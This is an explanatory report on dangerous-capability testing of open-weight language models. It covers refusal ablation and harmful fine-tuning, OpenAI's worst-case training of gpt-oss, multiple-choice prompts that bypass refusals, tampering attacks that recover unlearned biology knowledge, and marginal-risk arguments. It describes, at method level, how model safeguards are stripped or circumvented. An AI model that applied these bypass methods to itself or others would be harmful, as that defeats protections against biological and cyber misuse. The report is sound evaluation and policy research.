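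Suppose a model earns a share s of the marks on a test and refuses a share r of the questions. Without refusals, it could score anywhere from s to s + r. A model that scores 30 percent and refuses 20 percent of the questions could therefore score between 30 and 50 percent if it answered them all. Dividing 30 percent by 0.8, the share it answered, gives 37.5 percent, but this assumes the refused questions are as hard as the others. For gpt-oss, s was 0 and r was close to 1, so the score gave no information about what the model knew.

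To narrow the range, testers can use jailbreaks, remove the model's refusals, or test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. Anyone can make one from open weights, but for a closed model, testers usually need the developer to supply it. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, so refusals did not affect its scores on them.

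### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, point out that the direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They multiplied two separate measurements instead:

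effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective capability after removal − effective capability before removal

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge whose biology questions were also used in *Deep Ignorance*. The software compares only the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The team had another language model write 1,111 such questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

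The study tested Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed refusals by ablation and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The table gives the biology results after ablation for the models where that worked, and after harmful fine-tuning for the other two. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

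| Model | Removal method | Accuracy before and after | Compliance before and after | Effective capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ablation | 57%, 56% | 2%, 67% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ablation | 66%, 66% | 3%, 85% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ablation | 73%, 74% | 0%, 98% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ablation | 82%, 82% | 18%, 99% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
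| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Fine-tuning | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ablation | 67%, 65% | 75%, 92% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ablation | 75%, 74% | 43%, 99% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ablation | 81%, 81% | 20%, 100% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Ablation | 84%, 84% | 21%, 98% | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Accuracy rises with model size, and removing refusals hardly changes it except in the smallest Qwen model. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that these models' safety training suppresses dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them, and that the gap between what the models know and what they will answer widens as model size increases.

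The overall trend supports them, but the gap between the original and ablated models has several causes. In the Llama family, the gap is largest at 8 billion weights because the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B already answered 18 percent of the dangerous questions. Between Llama's 1B and 8B models, about half the rise in effective capability comes from ablation working better on the larger model, not from greater knowledge. In the Qwen family, the gap widens with size in large part because the larger original models are better at refusing.

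A small gap between a model's performance with and without safeguards can mean that the model has little dangerous capability or that it rarely refused in the first place. A model with no refusal training would have a gap of zero, however dangerous it was. For a decision about releasing weights, the model's capability without safeguards matters more than the gap.

Even that number is a rough measure. A model that guessed on every four-option question and complied with every request would score 0.25. Multiplying the two averages also assumes a model is equally accurate on the harmless test questions and the dangerous ones. If it does worse on the dangerous ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge it might, the product overstates what an attacker would get.

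Removing the safeguards can also damage a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The team asked the models 100 ordinary trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the written answers. Llama 3.1 8B's quality score was 93 percent originally, 92 percent after ablation and 70 percent after harmful fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the biology questions was still 73 percent after fine-tuning. The damage was smaller in the 405B model, whose quality score fell from 97 to 92 percent.

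Fifty harmless examples were enough to raise Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on biology questions from 0 to 74 percent. This is surprising because many of the harmless examples in the dataset show a model refusing a harmful request.

Attempts to remove safeguards sometimes failed for reasons that had little to do with safety. The ablation software found no suitable direction in the smallest Qwen model, which already answered most dangerous questions. The 405B Llama model was too large for the toolkit on the team's eight chips, and the team couldn't make a good ablated copy of a compressed version. A tester who had only ablation would have no ablated copy of either model to measure, but this wouldn't show that the safeguards held.

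### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

The toolkit measures the knowledge already in a model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI also tried to find out how much more dangerous an attacker could make it.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on high-end chips. At $3 an hour, that is about $6 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker may therefore be limited by expertise and data at least as much as by money.

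In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The team created a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. With some tuning, this version kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The team also trained one copy of the model to be better at biology and another to be better at hacking. The biology copy trained on expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberately inserted errors, and practised searching the web while it reasoned. The hacking copy practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find hidden text. It could use a terminal and the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

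The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team used a helpful-only o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

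### Results in biology

The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | gpt-oss against helpful-only o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above 63%, below 80% | 1 point above |
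| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for 52 procedures that are not online | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below | Below |

The model answered text questions well but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the team had added training data for that task. Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

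SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average across four of them, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The model card also covers SecureBio's manual red-teaming and longer design tasks, and places gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

In this study, Wallace and colleagues also found that OpenAI's data filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved, after training both models not to refuse. The two did about equally well on biology.

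### Results in hacking

Extra training helped less with hacking. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model tested, including o3, scored zero without hints in five simulated networks where it had to carry out a whole attack.

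The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its performance. Web access didn't help much either. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4 percent. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging how long a command would take, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

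The team tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model on successful solutions from an earlier version of o3, and had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of these added more than 4 points. They also estimated how many tries the model would need, using a version of the formula for repeated attempts:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

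The parameter α accounts for attempts that tend to fail together. When α is below 1, each extra attempt adds less than it would if the attempts were independent. According to the fitted curve, solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

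OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How well OpenAI's conclusion holds up

OpenAI claimed that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

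The comparison behind the claim about other open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and gave them no browsing tool in OpenAI's own biology tests. They used only jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around refusals, which they acknowledge underestimates the other models' worst-case abilities. Correcting the underestimate would make gpt-oss look less exceptional, so it does not weaken OpenAI's claim. But the other models' scores are a poor estimate of what an attacker could have done with open models in 2025.

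The claim about the High threshold depends on how close OpenAI came to the model's real limit. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every skill, and that their tools were basic. They also didn't try retraining the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. More elaborate setups, such as several agents sharing the work, might have done better.

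Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added a troubleshooting test with unpublished material and counted refusals separately from other failures. It did not act on a recommendation to generate several attempts on every test and keep the best, because it expected little gain from full reruns. The hacking results support that expectation for hacking but are weaker evidence for it in biology.

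The baselines are also out of date. o3 is more than a year old, and open models have improved a lot since then. No model in OpenAI's 2025 test completed a simulated network attack unaided, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes an open model that did so in 2026. The networks were different, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the improvement. Still, a finding that gpt-oss was safe to release in August 2025 is very weak evidence about newer models.

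The finding could also become outdated for gpt-oss itself. Its weights don't change, but an attacker today can give it better tools and train it further on data written by stronger models. For its training data, OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into laboratory procedures, and some downloadable models are now more capable than o3.

### Why multiple-choice tests can bypass refusal

The Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested did about as well on WMDP before their refusals were removed as after. The scoring method ignored refusals, but the question format also matters. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions both with the original four options and without any options, so that the model had to write its own answer. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight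 times.

Llama refused some of the open questions in most of the ten runs. It almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, although the scoring allowed refusals. It chose the right option about as often on these questions as on ones it never refused, so its refusals of the open questions did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

The team examined how this happens inside the model using the tuned lens, a tool that estimates from a middle layer's activations which token the model will output. With an open question, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually from about layer 11 in both models. With a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero.

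Llama's activations showed a similar difference. Their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open-form questions that Llama usually refused. For the same questions with options, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests.

The team then disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the average probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the small rise in refusal probability suggests that these ten heads are only part of the cause. Changes to the prompt indicated that the instruction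 to reply with a letter was the main trigger.

The evidence from Qwen is weaker. Qwen refused few open questions, so the comparison of its activations relied on only 67 refused items. Disabling heads also had less effect.

A multiple-choice score mainly measures what a model knows, so a developer can't use it to show that the model refuses dangerous requests. Multiple-choice tests do let testers measure knowledge without first removing the model's refusals. Behind an API, the provider's filter can still interfere, as it did when Agarwal tested Claude Sonnet 4.6.

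Dangerous capability also requires more than knowledge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat a strong individual expert on multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, but did worse than experts when it had to explain in writing why a procedure had failed.

### When the measured ceiling is too low

A model may score below its full ability even after its refusals are removed, because results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best. For example, CAISI used a prompt format from Z.ai in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI says its hacking tests probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tune the setup to them.

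Missing tools can have a larger effect. Much of the gain in the gpt-oss biology tests came from web browsing, so a test without it would have underestimated what the model could do. gpt-oss also can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory, but an attacker could pair it with a model that can.

The method used to remove the safeguards can also damage the model and reduce what it can do. Comparing the model's performance on harmless tasks before and after the removal can reveal this damage. The tasks should require written answers, because multiple-choice scores did not show the damage that fine-tuning did to Llama 3.1 8B.

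Testers can also increase the effort until the score stops rising. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, which made no difference to the scores. But a plateau like this shows only that more of the same kind of effort won't raise the score. A new tool or better training data still could.

A model can score zero on a long task even if it usually succeeds at each step. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would finish the whole attack about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰), so a tester who ran it ten times would probably see no successes. If better tools raised its success rate to 90 percent per step, it would finish about 35 percent of the time.

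Partial credit gives more information in these cases. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios in one set of tests, but often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of building browser exploits, but gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome, in none of the 41 tasks. The best comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

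Partial scores don't show why a model stops. UK AISI could not tell from GLM-5.2's progress through a simulated network whether the model lacked a hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Better software around the model might help with planning, while a missing skill might need more training. Reading the transcripts can help, as it did with gpt-oss.

Hints can also help show which skills a model lacks. OpenAI tested models on simulated networks with only a goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. A model that succeeds with the plan but not without it probably has the technical skills and lacks the ability to plan. OpenAI's model card says no model succeeded with hints, but its research paper implies that some did.

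### What pre-release tests of newer models need to cover

Which missing test matters most depends on the field. Recent open models have often attempted hacking tasks without any tampering, as GLM-5.2 did in tests by CAISI and SaferAI, and Kimi K3 did in tests by the British and American institutes. For these models, the larger unknown is how much further training in hacking would improve their skills.

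A model's refusals can still hide what it can do in biology, as may have happened in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI's test of sensitive biology questions measured how often the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A version with its safeguards removed would need a separate accuracy test.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws in controlled environments during its original training, then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety tests and stronger controls. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 without its restrictions in September, when people could already download the model.

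A developer could run a similar test during a two-week delay, since removing refusals can take minutes or hours. Repeating OpenAI's skill training would probably take longer, mainly because experts have to collect the data and check the answers. A developer would therefore need to start that training before announcing a release date.

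## What API results say about the risk of releasing weights

Moonshot and Z.ai have both offered new models through an API before publishing the weights. Outside testers therefore first examine such a model as part of a service, but a few days later anyone can download the model and run it without that service. Only some of the test results still apply to a downloaded copy.

### Which results carry over

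Someone who has the weights can send the model any prompt that an API customer can send. They can also edit the model, retrain it and write the start of its answers. The attacks open to an API customer are therefore a subset of the attacks open to an owner, which means that:

most harmful result of any API attack ≤ most harmful result of any attack on the weights

If a tester gets something dangerous through the API, the released model would be at least that dangerous. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because people who have the weights can try attacks that the API doesn't allow.

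| Result through the API | Does it apply to the downloaded model? | Reason | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model completed a dangerous task | Yes, as a lower bound | The owner can run the same task with more attempts, better tools or extra training | Same weights, and the owner can get any tools the provider supplied |
| A jailbreak worked | Yes, as a lower bound | The owner can use the same prompt, with no filter in the way and no patch to stop it | Same weights, with no further refusal training before release |
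| Fine-tuning through the provider's service removed refusals | Yes, as a lower bound | The owner can train on the same data, and nobody screens it | Same starting weights |
| The model refused a share of requests | No | The owner can remove refusals | Same weights, template and system prompt, and even then only for people who leave the model unmodified |
| A filter blocked a share of requests or answers | No, it gives no information about the weights | The filter is separate software, and the owner need not run it | Nothing; a perfect match doesn't help |
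| The model failed a task | Only as weak evidence | A refusal, a filter, a missing tool or too few attempts may explain the failure, and training could add the skill | Same weights, and testing as thorough as an attacker's |

The last column matters because the inequality holds only if the API served the model that the developer later publishes. A provider may connect the model to a search engine or pass some requests to a different model, and then a success is evidence about the whole service rather than the model alone. The developer may also change the weights between the test and the release. Extra refusal training could block a particular jailbreak without removing any skill, so a skill demonstrated in testing is more likely than a working jailbreak prompt to survive a late change.

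After the release, testers can check whether the downloaded weights match the model they tested through the API by rerunning a sample of the prompts with the same settings. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, either the model version or the setup has changed.

### How much prompt attacks miss

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly measured the difference between the two sets of attacks. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

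They tried eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt, including the gradient-guided string search from Zou and colleagues. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered the numbers inside it as it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it in different ways. Each attack had to work across all the questions at once, because otherwise it could have scored well by forcing a particular answer without restoring any knowledge.

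The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25 percent, for the best checkpoint from four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM, which trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
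| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who could only send prompts would conclude that the circuit-breaking model contained almost no knowledge of the subject, since the best of five attacks raised its score by 2 points. Tampering raised the score by 40 points, nearly to the original model's level.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 points for every method that had left the model usable. A single step on 64 examples recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Because so little training was needed, most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. TAR resisted all but one of nine fine-tuning attacks, but the model it produced scored 0.12 on a test of written responses, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

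This is a strong reason for a developer about to publish weights not to rely on prompt tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

### What tampering can tell the developer of a closed model

Any developer worries about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues also used the same experiments to study whether tampering could predict how well those attacks would work.

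Each model underwent two fine-tuning attacks that used biology texts. On 64 of the 65 models, the more effective of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. UK AISI then contributed an attack it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

A company that never intends to publish its weights can use this result by fine-tuning a private copy and treating the score as a cautious estimate of what outsiders might one day extract with prompts. This estimate is likely to be too high, sometimes by a lot. For the circuit-breaking model, it would have been around 66 percent, while the prompts reached 28 percent. A company that planned for 66 percent would be well prepared, but it might restrict a model that hardly anyone could exploit through an API.

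Fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit either, since UK AISI's attack did better than fine-tuning on five models. All 65 models came from one small Llama model, and checkpoints from the same method resemble one another, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent tests. Results could differ for a larger model or a newer kind of prompt attack.

Milder tampering (deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text) tended to work best on the same models where prompt attacks worked best, and this was also true of UK AISI's attack. The team also used four attacks to forecast how well the most successful of the other prompt attacks would work on each model. The correlation between forecast and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included some tampering attacks. The gain is modest, but these attacks take little compute.

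The team repeated the work with nine published versions of the Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again usually did better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of the two methods were correlated.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released them under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement, but purely internal use does not require one.

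The test included The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

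K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, the browser exploit test in which it never managed to run its own code. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

K3 completed the attack through the API, so anyone with enough chips to run the released weights can do at least this well against a small, weakly defended network, provided they already have a way in. Because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the result doesn't show that K3 could succeed against a company that monitors its systems. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work through the API, so someone running the weights would not need a jailbreak for similar tasks.

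The failures are much less informative. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, ten attempts will all fail 35 percent of the time, and the institutes would then have reported that K3 couldn't finish the attack. Zero successes on 41 browser tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent on such tasks.

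The test also didn't involve any further training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. It came out three months after K3, and in UK AISI's later hacking tests it matched a leading closed model from June. Few attackers could pay for such a training run, but further training could clearly draw far more skill from the weights that the institutes tested in July than K3 had shown by then.

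### Comparing models with and without their safeguards

The two institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. This is a reasonable way to compare capability, since K3 did not refuse the work either.

It is a poor guide to what an attacker can get, because the public versions of those models keep their safeguards. Suppose the filters on a typical top American model stop a share f of the exploit work it would otherwise do successfully. An attacker who can't get past them is left with:

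76.2 × (1 − f)

This falls below K3's 32.2 once f exceeds 58 percent, which makes the weaker model the better tool for this attacker. The threshold is rough because real filters block some tasks more than others and some attackers will find jailbreaks. Still, we can't tell whether releasing K3 adds to the risk just from knowing that it is well behind its American rivals.

### How far open models trail closed ones

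An API test of a closed model can also give early warning about future open models. UK AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that scores about the same, then counting the months between their releases.

UK AISI's July 2026 estimate used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

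The range describes the best open models, but not all of them fit it. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI puts less weight on the network results than on the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

In the spring of 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. Its July estimate could not show whether open models would follow. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, showed that the open-weight K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached that level before, and K3.1 Pro did so even though Moonshot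 had removed hacking data from its training. Neither model finished UK AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI judges that the gap has broadly held. If it continues to hold, defenders have roughly that long after a closed model shows a new hacking skill before anyone can download a model with a similar skill and run it without the provider's filters. The estimate is based on a few models, and one unusually strong release could shorten the next gap.

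### Release as an irreversible step

A wrong conclusion from a test does more harm when the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose a model has a flaw that causes the same amount of harm each month, and the developer discovers it after two months. If the model is behind an API, the developer withdraws it and the harm stops after two months. If people use downloaded copies for two years, the same flaw causes twelve times as much harm. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening an API.

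Staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, lets a developer gather that evidence before publishing the weights, a step it can't reverse. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) recounts that the company withheld the model over worries about spam and offensive text, then published the weights nine months later.

Recent stages have been much shorter. Moonshot promised that the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro would follow the opening of the API by about eleven days. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quotes a view that substantial research into a model's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Eleven days is enough to find jailbreaks and run some hacking tests, as UK AISI and CAISI did, but too short to study how people actually misuse a model.

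The API stage is more useful if the developer collects results that will still apply after release. Casper and colleagues suggest offering a fine-tuning service as one of the stages, so that testers can retrain the model while the developer still holds the weights. Casper and colleagues also point out that the developer would usually not want to screen the training data at this stage, because the purpose is to see what people would do with an open model. Without screening, the service itself is dangerous, so it would be safest to limit it to vetted testers.

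They also describe technical compromises between releasing and withholding a model. A developer could publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the full model independently. This slows the model down, because it has to contact the server for every token, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct a small missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, also rejects the idea that developers must choose between fully open and fully closed.

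These stages reduce risk only if a bad result can change the release plan. A developer who announces the weights' release date on the day the API opens makes that release harder to delay or cancel.

### Marginal risk

Even a model with a proven dangerous skill may add little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a release decision should therefore consider marginal risk:

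marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

They set out six steps for estimating it. The table applies them to K3.1 Pro and hacking, as an illustration.

| Step | Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat and the attacker | A criminal group that can rent chips and targets companies with weak security |
| Estimate the risk without the release | The group could use Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, or try to jailbreak a closed model |
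| List existing defences | Software updates, network monitoring, and the filters and bans on closed models |
| Look for evidence of added risk | K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, and its owner can remove every safeguard |
| Judge how easily society could defend itself | Companies can run the same model on their own systems to find flaws first |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody has measured how many attackers lack the skill but could run a model of this size |

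Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, biological weapons and faked voices. Six were incomplete. They didn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reached different conclusions for different threats. In early 2024, it rated the marginal risk of open models as low for software that searches for security flaws, because it found no case of an attacker succeeding with one and defenders could use the same tools. It rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because image models fine-tuned by users were already causing harm and some ran on a phone.

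The conclusion about hacking is now out of date. It covered only the search for flaws, and an open model has since completed an entire simulated attack. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. The 4-to-7-month gap gives them that advantage only if they have access to the leading closed models and use them during that time.

The assessed risk also depends on which models the release is compared with. K3.1 Pro only equalled a closed model from June, so it met Moonshot's aim of not advancing the frontier of hacking ability, but it was a clear advance over models that anyone could download. The comparison with downloadable models is closer to the real change in risk, because an attacker who can't get past Anthropic's filters gains nothing from Mythos 5. However, Kapoor and colleagues caution that a closed model's safeguards may be weak, and that an assessor should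 check them before assuming they keep attackers out.

### Whether small increases add up

Every release can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose developers allow any release that raises the current level of risk by no more than 5 percent. Twenty releases that each raised it by 5 percent would all pass, and the risk would end up 2.65 times as high as at the start (1.05²⁰). Under a limit of 50 percent above the original level, the ninth release would have failed.

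*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection to comparing each new model with the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they use that baseline or an earlier one, such as the technology of 2023, and recommends that developers state which baseline they use.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) looks at how companies apply the idea to one another. As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that judges risk this way could weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

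OpenAI and Anthropic replied that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, strict safeguards on their own model do little to lower the total risk. OpenAI added that it would stay more protective than the rival and announce any change publicly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", but says fixed ones could handicap careful developers if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

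Williams and colleagues answer that a company can rarely verify its side of this argument, because it would have to know what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and that relaxing its own would make no real difference. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them even if the first is just as unsafe. Two models with different strengths may also do more damage together than either could alone.

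Another reply is that the same disaster can only happen once. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A reader responded with an example in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and any such AI has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe. The total risk is 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The author agreed that the original estimate was too simple. But the example also strengthens the objection, because the third developer could honestly report a small marginal risk in a situation that nobody should accept.

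The objection is especially strong for open weights because a published model stays in the baseline permanently, while the developer of a closed model can restore its safeguards if the total risk grows too high. Each release also makes the next one look safer. The first open model at the level of Mythos 5 carries nearly all the marginal risk, and a second one a month later carries very little, which rewards developers who wait for someone else to release first.

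Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether a particular release would change anything, but it can't set a limit on total risk. A developer could compare the model both with what attackers can freely use today and with what they could use on a fixed earlier date. Readers would then see how much risk the release adds and how much has accumulated since that date. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

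### What developers report

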